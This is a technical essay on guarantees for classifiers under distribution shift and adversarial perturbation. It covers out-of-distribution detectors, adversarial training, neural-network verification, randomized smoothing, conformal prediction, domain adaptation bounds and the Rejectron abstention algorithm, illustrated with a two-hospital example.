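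Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither score measures whether an input came from the training distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide all its probability between the two. If an aeroplane has a feature that happens to separate dogs from cats, the classifier may label it a dog with almost complete confidence, while an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog together gets low confidence. Distances fail when training did not require the network to learn the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The distance score ranked a dog as less familiar than a known object in only 54 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

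Benchmarks for detectors usually treat one dataset as familiar and a few others as unfamiliar, and score detectors on how well they rank the second group as less familiar. A detector can do well by picking up whatever happens to distinguish those datasets. Li and colleagues also measured how many unfamiliar images detectors would accept in use, testing 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, detectors that used scores based on the classifier's output accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

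Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at B are unlike any at A, and the detector performs at this level. It misses 60 of the 100, and the classifier then treats them as ordinary cases. It refers the other 40 to a doctor, along with 45 of the 900 familiar patients, so more than half of its referrals are false alarms.

The usual remedies help less than one might hope:

- Ensembles measure how much several networks disagree. With more training data they agree more, including about unfamiliar inputs, so this signal weakens as the data grow.
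- Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about a collection of strange images. In one comparison it improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.
- Larger networks learn more features. But even for the largest that Li and colleagues tested, they trained a simple separating rule on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still left an error of over 5 per cent on a difficult benchmark. A real detector has no unfamiliar images to learn from.

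*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, keyhole surgery and brain scans. Detectors that use confidence tend to do well on everyday photographs, but they did little better than guessing on these medical images. On the harder unfamiliar datasets, the standard confidence score ranked the unfamiliar image as stranger than the familiar one in 53 per cent of pairs. For brain scans from a different scanner or a different type of MRI, it did so in only 37 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In the surgical images, the classifier's average confidence was 79 per cent when it recognised a grasping instrument, but 94 per cent when it gave the same label to instruments it had not been trained on, from robotic operations on pigs.

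Distances worked better. The best detector, which combines distances from many layers of the network, reached 96 per cent, but it responded mainly to differences in equipment. It separated tissue slides almost perfectly when the scanner, institution and species had all changed, and did much worse when the slides came from the same scanner and only the type of cell was new. A hospital using such a detector might therefore miss a new disease, even if it were alerted to a new scanner. The best detector also needs examples of unfamiliar data to set the weights of its layers, and Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors with samples from the unfamiliar datasets. B could not do that for patients it has not yet seen, so its results would probably be worse.

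Even when an alarm is correct, the doctors may not know how to respond. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), standard detectors typically can't distinguish a change in image quality from the appearance of a new kind of object. The classifier may still answer correctly when only the image quality has changed, but it can't when the object is of a new kind.

Another approach is to predict the classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some artificial changes, such as adding noise to an image, but not for all the shifts that occur in practice.

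### Where heuristics have held up

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence in these re-tests. For each training image x with label y, the program searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the loss L, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed image. In symbols, the aim is to find

min_θ E[max_δ L(θ; x + δ, y)],

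where E is the average over the training data. No program can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the method relies on an attack and comes with no proof. Yet Athalye and colleagues could not refute the published claims for it, and AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy by only three points. Its developers had also run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The most robust defences in Croce and Hein's comparison were all variations of the method. The protection is narrow, however. A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel gains only limited robustness to other kinds of change, and a new scanner may alter pixels by far more than 8/255.

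Heuristics also work when networks or perturbations are too large for theorems to guarantee much. Certificates can prove that no perturbation within a small bound changes a model's answer, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the perturbations they cover are usually smaller than those people fail to notice. Developers can test a large network with attacks, or attach a detector to it, without such a proof. Detectors can also catch gross mistakes, such as a file sent to the wrong program. In the brain-scan benchmark, several of them flagged every scan of a heart or an abdomen as unfamiliar.

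Shared tests have also made claims more reliable. Before AutoAttack, readers could hardly compare defences whose developers had each chosen their own attacks. Now readers can easily dismiss defences that fail the standard test, and specialists can spend their time on those that pass. Software can find some faulty evaluations. In *Auto-ART* (2026), an automatic check detected 11 of 12 known cases in which a defence interfered with the attack's calculations, although with so few cases its true success rate could be as low as 64 per cent.

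### Telling a strong claim from a weak one

Someone who has to rely on a heuristic claim can look for these signs of strength:

- The developers state which changes they allowed, what the attacker knew and what accuracy remained, and they publish the code and the trained model. Other researchers can then try to refute the claim.
- People who did not build the defence designed attacks for it after it was finished, and they report what they tried. An attack borrowed from an earlier defence counts for much less.
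- The attack passes basic checks. It finds planted failures, succeeds more often as the limit on changes grows, and always succeeds when there is no limit. Random guessing does not find failures that it missed.
- The developers count an input as safe only if it survived every attack, and they describe the worst cases along with the average.
- They report accuracy on ordinary inputs next to that of a good classifier without the defence.
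- For a detector, the unfamiliar test data played no part in its tuning and resemble the changes that its users expect. The developers report how many unfamiliar inputs it accepts at the threshold in use.
- The claim has survived several years of serious attempts to break it. A new defence cannot have this sign, however carefully its developers tested it.

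## How to read a guarantee: what is assumed and what may vary

A heuristic claim leaves open the possibility that an untried attack would succeed. A theorem removes that doubt for the inputs it covers, provided its premises hold. Premises are easier to examine than a system's behaviour, because a theorem lists them all and there are usually only a few. Hospital B's doctors can compare their records with A's to see whether the mix of patients differs, and ask whether both hospitals carry out the treatment in the same way. They can't confirm that some rule in the chosen class is right about every patient, but they will know they are relying on that assumption.

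The proof itself could also contain a mistake, though computers can now check for that. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) presents all its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

Five questions cover most of what a user needs to know about a guarantee:

1. Which inputs may vary, and how far?
2. What must be true of the labels?
3. Does the bound hold for each input, or only on average?
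4. With what probability can it fail?
5. Can the user compute it from the data at hand?

Hospital A can answer all five questions for the classical guarantee. Future patients must come from the same source as the records, and some rule in the class must be right about every patient. The bound is an average over patients, it fails with probability at most δ, and the hospital can calculate it before collecting any records. For Hospital B, the first answer is enough to show that the guarantee doesn't apply, because its patients come from a different source.

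### Checking every small change to an input

A perturbation certificate is a proof that changing a given input within a stated limit cannot alter a classifier's answer. It covers every permitted change, whereas an attack tests only a few thousand.

Verification programs can prove a guarantee for a whole range of inputs by sending the range through the network at once. For example, a tiny network might take one number x between −1 and 1, compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and add the two. Its developers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each part lies between 0 and 1, so the program can at first conclude only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. It therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second part is zero, and if x is negative, the first part is zero. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. A real network has thousands of such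 parts, and each split can double the number of cases, so programs look for tighter bounds to avoid splitting, but they still run out of time on some inputs.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verification programs on 3,373 problems. The winner proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182, leaving about 6 per cent unsolved. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner's developers, who also supplied some of the test networks, had simplified two modern designs to make them easier to verify.

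Verification programs can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. The winner had one such failure and the fourth-placed program had 94. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. Many of the programs also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds at every step, so an answer very close to the boundary can differ from the proven one.

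Certificates are easier to obtain for networks whose developers trained them with certification in mind. Ladner and colleagues give results for some of the best of these on CIFAR-10:

| Limit on each colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Certified correct | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

At 8/255, the network's true robust accuracy must therefore lie between 35.5 and 36.8 per cent. Attacks alone could not establish this range, because they give only an upper limit. But the most robust model on RobustBench classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly and withstands the known attacks on 75 per cent. Even if a stronger attack halved the latter figure to 37.5 per cent, it would still be slightly above the certified 35.5 per cent. Someone who needs high accuracy might reasonably choose the RobustBench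 model, even without a proof of its robustness.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks that are too large to verify exactly. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most common label has probability at least pA and every other label at most pB, the winner of the vote stays the same for any change to the image smaller than

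R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, and R is about 1.16. An attacker limited to changes of size 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

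The proof considers the worst network that fits the known facts. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a distance of 1, and we know only that the network gives the top label to 99 per cent of the noisy copies of the original. In the worst case, the network gives that label to every image on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The boundary lies 2.326 × 0.5, or 1.16, from the original image. After the shift it is 0.16 away, and 63 per cent of the noisy copies still get the top label. A shift of 1.16 would tie the vote. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because for any larger shift there is a network that also gives the top label to 99 per cent of the original's noisy copies but whose vote flips.

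The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so developers can take any existing classifier and put a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, in front of it to remove the noise. Cleaning images with a generative model was one of the heuristic defences that failed when researchers re-tested it. In smoothing, the same idea has a proof. If the network classifies the cleaned images poorly, its answer gets fewer votes and a smaller radius, but the guarantee still holds.

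Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates it by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the radius was too large. If the votes are too close, the program abstains, so an attacker can prevent it from answering by pushing an image towards a tie.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if 10,000 noisy copies all agree, we can say with 99.9 per cent confidence that at most about 6.9 in 10,000 would disagree. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.6. Sun and colleagues report figures that fit this limit. On ImageNet, an existing smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 64 per cent at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 2. Doubling the noise raised the accuracy at radius 2 to 24 per cent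 but lowered it at radius 0.5 to 48 per cent. Their own method chooses the noise level separately for each image, so it needs a second certificate for that choice, and the two certificates' chances of failure add up.

The best results have improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 1 and 12 per cent at radius 3. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reached 64 and 29 per cent at the same radii by training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. They tested only 100 images, so the 64 per cent figure could easily be off by 9 points.

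The failure probability applies to each certificate. A hospital that certified 1,000 scans at 0.1 per cent should expect up to one radius that is too large. This would lead to an error only if someone also altered that scan in a harmful way. But a user who can tolerate only one error in 100,000 would need a much smaller failure probability. Cohen and colleagues' method allows this while reducing the radius only slightly.

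### Unchanged answers and correct answers

These certificates assume nothing about the labels because they don't show that the classifier's answer is right. If a classifier mistakes an unfamiliar instrument for a grasper, a certificate proves only that it will keep making this mistake when the image changes slightly. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, point out that a classifier that gives every input the same label passes every certification. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the classifier also labels correctly, but it requires labelled test images and is an average over them.

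Balcan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, but they assume that the true labels follow a rule in the concept class. Their learner considers all the rules in the class that fit the training data. Where these rules agree, the answer must be right if the assumption holds. The learner attaches a reliability radius to each answer, and the answer is correct unless the assumption fails or someone has altered the input by at least that radius.

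In the blood-marker example, A's records show benefit up to level 40 and none from 42 upwards. Every cut-off that fits these records predicts benefit at all levels up to 40, so for a new patient at level 35 the radius is 5. If the laboratory misread the patient's level by less than 5, the prediction is still correct. No learner can safely claim a larger radius on the same data and assumptions. For a patient at level 41, some of the fitting cut-offs predict benefit and others don't, so the learner abstains.

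This guarantee holds for each patient separately, whichever hospital the patient comes from, but only if the true rule is a cut-off. If the treatment also fails at very low levels and A's records include no patients with such levels, the learner's predictions for all those patients will be confident and wrong. The records would not reveal the error, because they fit a cut-off perfectly.

### Sets of labels that usually contain the truth

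Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the usual method, which works with any classifier that gives each label a probability.

Suppose hospital A wants sets of possible outcomes that include the actual outcome 90 per cent of the time. The hospital takes 99 patients whose outcomes it knows and whose data were not used to train the classifier. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the actual outcome, so a high score means the classifier was badly wrong. The hospital sorts the scores and uses the 90th smallest as a threshold. For a new patient, it calculates a score for each possible outcome and keeps the outcomes whose scores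 don't exceed the threshold. The resulting set may contain "benefit", "no benefit", both or neither.

The proof assumes only that the 99 old patients and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. Independent patients from a single source are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new patient's true score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the lowest 90, which has a 90 per cent chance. In general, with n old patients and a tolerated error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The chance that the set contains the truth is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

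The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is. If its probabilities were random noise, the sets would still contain the correct label 90 per cent of the time, but they would be useless to a doctor. The 90 per cent is an average over possible samples of 99 patients, and the true coverage for any particular sample typically differs from it by about 3 points.

The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of patients changes. Suppose 5 per cent of hospital A's patients have kidney disease, and the classifier always assigns almost zero probability to their true outcome. Their scores are the highest and lie above the threshold, so the sets omit the true outcome for all of them. The sets contain the true outcome for about 94.7 per cent of the other patients, so overall coverage is 90 per cent, as the theorem requires. At hospital B, half of the patients have kidney disease. Even if every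 patient responds to the treatment exactly as at A, coverage at B falls to about 47 per cent.

The failure was already present at A but didn't show in the average. Hospitals can calibrate separately for kidney patients, but only if someone has thought to look at that group. B could also restore the average guarantee for its own patients by calibrating on about a hundred of them whose outcomes it knows.

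### Bounding the error at the other hospital

Domain adaptation bounds address B's situation directly. They use A's labelled records and B's unlabelled ones to limit the error of a rule h at B. In the standard version, which Stavropoulos sets out,

error at B ≤ error at A + λ + discrepancy.

For every other rule f in the concept class, h and f disagree about some share of A's patients and some share of B's. The discrepancy is the largest amount, over all such f, by which the share at B exceeds the share at A. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error at A and error at B that any single rule in the class achieves.

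To prove the bound, let f be the rule that achieves λ. Wherever h is wrong at B, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too, so the error of h at B is at most their disagreement at B plus the error of f at B. Their disagreement at B is at most their disagreement at A plus the discrepancy. They can disagree about one of A's patients only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement at A is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these bounds, the error of h at B is at most the error of h at A, plus λ, which is the sum of f's errors at A and B, plus the discrepancy.

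Suppose marker levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at A and from 20 to 60 at B, and the learned cut-off of 41 is exactly right for A. A cut-off of 20 would classify everyone between 20 and 41 differently, which is 52.5 per cent of B's patients and 21 per cent of A's. The discrepancy is the largest such difference for any cut-off, which is this one, 31.5 percentage points. Both hospitals can estimate the discrepancy from records without outcomes, although the computation is intractable for some simple classes of rules.

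Estimating λ requires outcomes from B. Consider two possible situations:

- The treatment works at B as it does at A. The cut-off of 41 makes no errors at either hospital, so λ is zero. The bound is 31.5 per cent, and the true error at B is zero.
- B's surgeons have so little practice that the treatment helps nobody. The learned rule is now wrong about all of B's patients below 41, which is 52.5 per cent of them. The best compromise between the hospitals is a cut-off of 20, which errs on 21 per cent of A's patients and none of B's, so λ is 21 per cent. The bound is 52.5 per cent, exactly equal to the true error.

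A's records and B's unlabelled records are identical in both situations, so no calculation on them can show whether B's bound is 31.5 or 52.5 per cent.

A's researchers might try to shrink the discrepancy by giving more weight to patients who resemble B's. If they use only records with levels between 20 and 60, the two groups match and the discrepancy falls to zero. If the treatment works equally well at both hospitals, the bound also falls to zero, but if it helps nobody at B, λ rises from 21 to 52.5 per cent and the bound does not change. The researchers would see the same fall in the discrepancy in both cases. Stavropoulos warns that reweighting can increase λ by any amount without anyone noticing.

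Stavropoulos removes one term from the bound. Suppose hospitals A and B are identical and the best rule in the class errs on 5 per cent of patients. The standard approach counts A's errors twice, once as training error and again in λ, and gives a bound of 15 per cent. Training for shift multiaccuracy instead avoids the extra term and gives 10 per cent. This training requires no outcomes from B, but λ remains in the bound, and in the worst case no method can eliminate it.

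### How wide the proven range is

A smoothing radius of 1.16 is a much larger number than the limit of 8/255, but it can exclude changes too small to see. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and making all of them brighter by one step out of 255 changes the image by a distance of 1.52, which is outside the certificate. The classifier would probably give the same answer, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

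One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe covers camera movements, which matter a great deal to an indoor robot. But the movements are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of a quarter of a thousandth of a degree, and any robot that drives across a room leaves this range at once. Testing the camera at a few hundred positions would be better evidence about the robot's daily work than a guarantee over this range, although it would prove nothing about the positions in between.

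Verification can cover a useful range when a network has few inputs. One benchmark tests networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can state requirements for whole ranges of these numbers. Another set of problems involves proving safety properties across the entire permitted range of a control system with two to six measurements. In these cases the proof may cover every situation the engineers planned for, but nobody can write down a similar range for all the scans a hospital might receive.

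Other theorems drop the limit on how far inputs may vary. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) covers perturbations of a known size and then arbitrary test examples, for which the learner must be allowed to abstain.

The table compares the three families with a heuristic claim.

| | Heuristic claim | Perturbation certificate | Conformal prediction | Domain adaptation bound |
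|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs may vary | Those the testers tried | All versions of one input within a set distance | New cases from the same source as the calibration cases | Any test distribution, but the bound grows with the discrepancy |
| What must be true of the labels | Altered inputs keep their labels | Nothing, but the certified answer may be wrong | Inputs and labels are related as in the calibration data | One rule in the class does well in both places |
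| Each input or an average | Average over the test set | Each input | Average over cases and calibration samples | Average over the test distribution |
| Chance of failure | Unknown | None for exact verification without software faults; often 0.1% per input for smoothing | The chosen error rate α, such as 10% | A chosen δ, because the terms are estimates from samples |
| Can the user compute it | Yes, but true robustness may be lower | Yes, if the network is small or there is time for many noisy copies | Yes, with about a hundred labelled cases or more | No, because λ requires test labels |

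## Guarantees for any test distribution by abstaining on single inputs

Hospital B still cannot calculate a bound on its errors. Conformal prediction requires outcomes from B, and the domain adaptation bound contains λ, which B cannot measure. In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any mix of patients at B and requires no outcomes from B. The classifier must be allowed to refuse to answer for some patients, and some rule in the concept class must be correct for everyone at both hospitals. Nobody had proved such a guarantee before, even for very simple classes of rules.

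### Why the task is impossible without help

If a classifier has to answer for every patient, no learner can limit its errors at B. Suppose A treats only adults and B treats only children. If the concept class contains rules that agree about all adults but disagree about children, A's records cannot show which rule is correct, however many records there are. Whatever the classifier predicts for a child they disagree about, some rule that fits the records gives the opposite answer. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) make the same argument in *Learning When to Stop* about systems that act over time, such as a self-driving car trained on dry, sunny roads that then meets a blizzard.

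Errors on inputs close to the training data are also a problem, because an adversary can repeat them. Suppose a platform's filter misses one illegal image in a million. A spammer who finds one of these images can post it a million times, and the filter will miss it every time. Making the filter more accurate doesn't help as long as the spammer can still find one error. Errors can also repeat without an adversary, since a new disease may produce thousands of similar scans, each of which looks normal on its own.

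Suppose a treatment works only for patients whose level of some blood marker lies within a certain range, and nobody knows the range. The concept class is then the set of intervals on a line, which has VC dimension 2. If A's records show that the treatment helped patients with levels from 30 to 50, but nobody at 28 or below or at 53 or above, the learner can abstain on patients between 28 and 30 and between 50 and 53 and make no errors on anyone else. Being allowed to abstain is therefore all the help the learner needs here.

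The problem is harder if none of A's 10,000 patients benefited, because the range could then lie in any gap between neighbouring levels in A's records. A learner that has not seen B's records could refuse to answer in every gap, but it would then refuse almost every new patient, even at A. The method of Balcan and colleagues would do this, because it abstains wherever the rules that fit the data disagree. The learner could instead predict "no benefit" in some gap, but if the true range fills that gap and all of B's patients have levels inside it, every prediction at B will be wrong.

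Unlabelled records from B solve the problem. Suppose B also has 10,000 records. The learner refuses to predict in every gap that contains more than 100 of them and predicts "no benefit" everywhere else. The true range contains none of A's patients, so it fits inside a single gap, and the learner is wrong about at most 100 of B's patients, or 1 per cent. It also refuses few patients at A, because fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 of B's records each. An average gap contains about 1 in 10,000 of A's future patients, so refusing 99 gaps excludes about 1 per cent of them, or about 6 per cent if those gaps are the widest.

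The learner therefore needs both the option to abstain and unlabelled test inputs. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that both are provably necessary.

Test inputs are often available in time to be useful. Some users already classify inputs in batches. A platform can classify images immediately and run the algorithm every night to find those that need a second look. Goldwasser and colleagues add that discovering a group of unusual lung scans would be valuable even after a delay. They also note that labelling a sample of test inputs may be impossible, for example when the inputs are private messages.

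### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues call their framework PQ learning, after the two distributions. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it accepts, meaning that it will answer for them. If f is the true rule, two probabilities measure how well it has done:

accepted error under Q = the probability that an input x from Q is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)

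rejection under P = the probability that an input x from P is not in S.

An algorithm PQ-learns a concept class if, for every P, every Q and every f in the class, the sum of these two probabilities is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The guarantee limits rejections at A, even though hospital B will use the classifier, because no algorithm can guarantee few rejections at B, whose patients may all be unlike A's. With no limit on rejections, an algorithm could reject every patient and make no errors. The limit at A prevents this, and it is a reasonable requirement because a useful classifier should classify patients like those in its training data.

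A limit on rejections at A also restricts rejections at B if the hospitals are similar. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of patients. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues show that

rejection under Q ≤ rejection under P + total variation distance.

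To see why, imagine producing B's patients by drawing patients from A and replacing a share of them equal to the total variation distance. Any patient whom the classifier refuses at B is either a replacement or someone it would also have refused at A.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 patients at hospital A and 1 in 5 at hospital B have an artificial heart valve, and the hospitals' other patients are alike. The distance between the two patient distributions is just under 20 per cent, so a classifier that refuses at most 1 per cent of A's patients refuses at most 21 per cent of B's.

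This bound can be far too loose. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies edible mushrooms. The training images are spread evenly over 100 species, and the test images over ten, of which nine are familiar and one is new. The distance is 0.91, although the classifier only needs to reject the new species, which makes up a tenth of the test images. A second bound is tighter here. If some inputs are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, the classifier rejects such inputs under Q with probability at most Λ times its rejection rate under P. The familiar species are ten times as common in the test images as in training. If the classifier rejects 0.1 per cent of images under P, the familiar species it rejects therefore make up at most 1 per cent of the test images. Adding the new species brings the total to at most 11 per cent.

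B can also measure its rejection rate without knowing any outcomes by running the classifier on more of its records. Several hospitals can share a classifier by pooling their unlabelled records with some of A's. If k hospitals do this, the algorithm must meet a limit of ε/(k + 1) on the pooled data to guarantee ε at each of them.

Another option is to accept or reject all of B's records together. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if nothing is known about the distributions, an efficient algorithm for this task can be used to build an efficient algorithm for abstaining on single records, and vice versa.

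### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues also gave a PQ learning algorithm, which they called Rejectron. It works as follows:

1. Run an ERM on A's labelled records to get a classifier h. Since some rule in the class is correct about every record, h makes no errors on them.
2. Consider all the rules in the class that agree with h on every one of A's records. Find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most records from B, counting only those that the algorithm still accepts.
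3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of B's records, refuse every input on which they disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop. Answer with h wherever it agrees with every rule that led to a refusal, and refuse everywhere else.

In the example where none of A's patients benefited, h predicts "no benefit" for everyone. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, one gap in A's records contains 2,000 of B's 10,000 patients, and another contains 300. In the first round, the algorithm finds an interval that covers the 2,000 patients and refuses them. In the second, it does the same for the 300. It then stops if no other gap contains more than 100 patients.

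An ERM can also do the search in step 2. The programmer builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each of A's records, with h's labels, and one copy of each accepted record from B, with the opposite of h's label. A rule that disagrees with h on even one of A's records makes at least n + 1 errors on this dataset, while h makes at most n. The ERM therefore returns a rule that agrees with h on all of A's records and disagrees with it as often as possible on B's accepted records. For some classes this search can take exponential time, but Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, found faster algorithms for well-behaved training distributions.

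The proof that few errors remain starts with A's records. Both f and h are correct about all of them, so the two rules agree there, and step 2 therefore considers f. On B's records, f disagrees with h exactly where h is wrong. If the accepted records that h gets wrong made up more than a share ε of B's records, step 2 would find f or a rule that disagrees with h even more often, and the algorithm would continue. So when it stops, these errors make up at most a share ε of B's records. The algorithm does not have to identify f or see any of B's outcomes.

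For the same reason, repeating an error no longer helps a spammer. Each copy of the image is one more test input on which f and h disagree, so enough copies force the algorithm to continue until it refuses the image. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a version of the guarantee that holds when an adversary sees h and the training data before choosing the test inputs.

To bound rejections at A, the proof first bounds the number of rounds, which is below 1/ε because each round refuses more than a share ε of B's records. No round refuses any of the n patients in A's records, because c and h agree on all of them. As in the classical proof, a set that contained a large share of A's patients would probably include at least one of these n. Each set that the algorithm could end up refusing depends on h and at most 1/ε other rules, so on 2n patients there are at most (2n)^(d(1/ε + 1)) such sets.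 The algorithm therefore refuses a share of at most about d/(nε) of A's future patients, up to a logarithmic factor.

A seemingly simpler method, which trains a classifier to separate A's inputs from B's and refuses whatever clearly belongs to B, fails in an example from Kalai and Kanade. In the example, the class consists of straight lines through the centre of a clock face, with one label on each side. The training points are at 12 and 6 o'clock, and the test points are at 12, 3, 6 and 9. The labels at 12 and 6 do not determine those at 3 and 9, so the learner has to refuse 3 and 9. But no line through the centre has 3 and 9 on one side and 12 and 6 on the other. Rejectron avoids the problem by finding a line that agrees with h at 12 and 6 and disagrees with it at 3 and 9.

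### Experiments with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten letters. They trained two classifiers, a random forest and a neural network, on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and made two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was ordinary lower-case letters from the same source. The other half of the "natural" set was capitals. For the other half of the "adversarial" set, they picked one image of each letter that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with an imperceptible change to a single pixel. On ordinary letters, the random forest had an error rate of 3.6 per cent and the neural network 1.3 per cent.

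They tested the simplest form of URejectron, a variant that ignores the labels when deciding what to refuse, rather than Rejectron itself. They trained a program to tell training images from test images and refused the images it confidently assigned to the test set. With a suitable threshold, this method refused few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted from either test set. They published these results only as graphs.

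For comparison, they gave exact figures for SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain without seeing any test inputs.

| Test images | Refused by SelectiveNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural set, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial set, half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

The last error rate probably covers only the repeated errors. Half of the adversarial set was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes, so its error rate on the whole set could not have been much above 50 per cent.

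SelectiveNet handled the capitals well, so seeing the test inputs is not always necessary. It failed on the repeated errors, as theory predicts for any method that decides what to refuse without seeing the test inputs. But a method that does see them can easily spot 24,000 near-copies of eight images. The experiment demonstrates the principle but gives little indication of how Rejectron would perform on medical records. Rejectron was the main motivation for the statistical test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

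### How much data the guarantee needs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's accepted error under Q is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate under P is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The factor of 2 appears because the guarantee covers future patients at B as well as those whose records the algorithm has seen. The table gives the bounds at δ = 0.01 for halfspaces on ten measurements, which have VC dimension d = 11. Each row assumes n labelled records from A and n unlabelled records from B. The second column gives the classical bound, which applies only if Q equals P.

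| Records from each hospital | Error if Q = P | Accepted error under any Q | Rejection under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 60% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 0.36% | 21% | 10.4% |
| 1 million | 0.043% | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

With 10,000 records, the guarantee is useless. With 10 million, which a large platform may have but a hospital probably doesn't, it still allows 24 accepted errors per 1,000 patients. Each hospital would have to supply about 120 trillion records to reach the limit of 1 in 100,000 that B needs for an irreversible operation.

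Much of the difference from the classical bound is unavoidable. The classical bound shrinks roughly like d/n and this one like √(d/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can do better than √(d/n), apart from constants and logarithms. Their proof uses a situation like this one. Hospital A's patients are spread evenly over 80,000 kinds, and hospital B's over just 283 of them. The treatment harms one of the 283 kinds and helps everyone else. A learner given 10,000 records from A sees only about 12 per cent of the kinds, so about 250 of the 283 are new to it. If it refuses to predict for all of these, it refuses about 0.3 per cent of A's patients. If it predicts benefit for all of them, it will probably be wrong about the harmful kind, which makes up about 0.35 per cent of B's patients. Both percentages are far above d/n, which is 0.01 per cent here. More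 unlabelled records from B would not help, because the difficulty remains even if the learner knows Q exactly.

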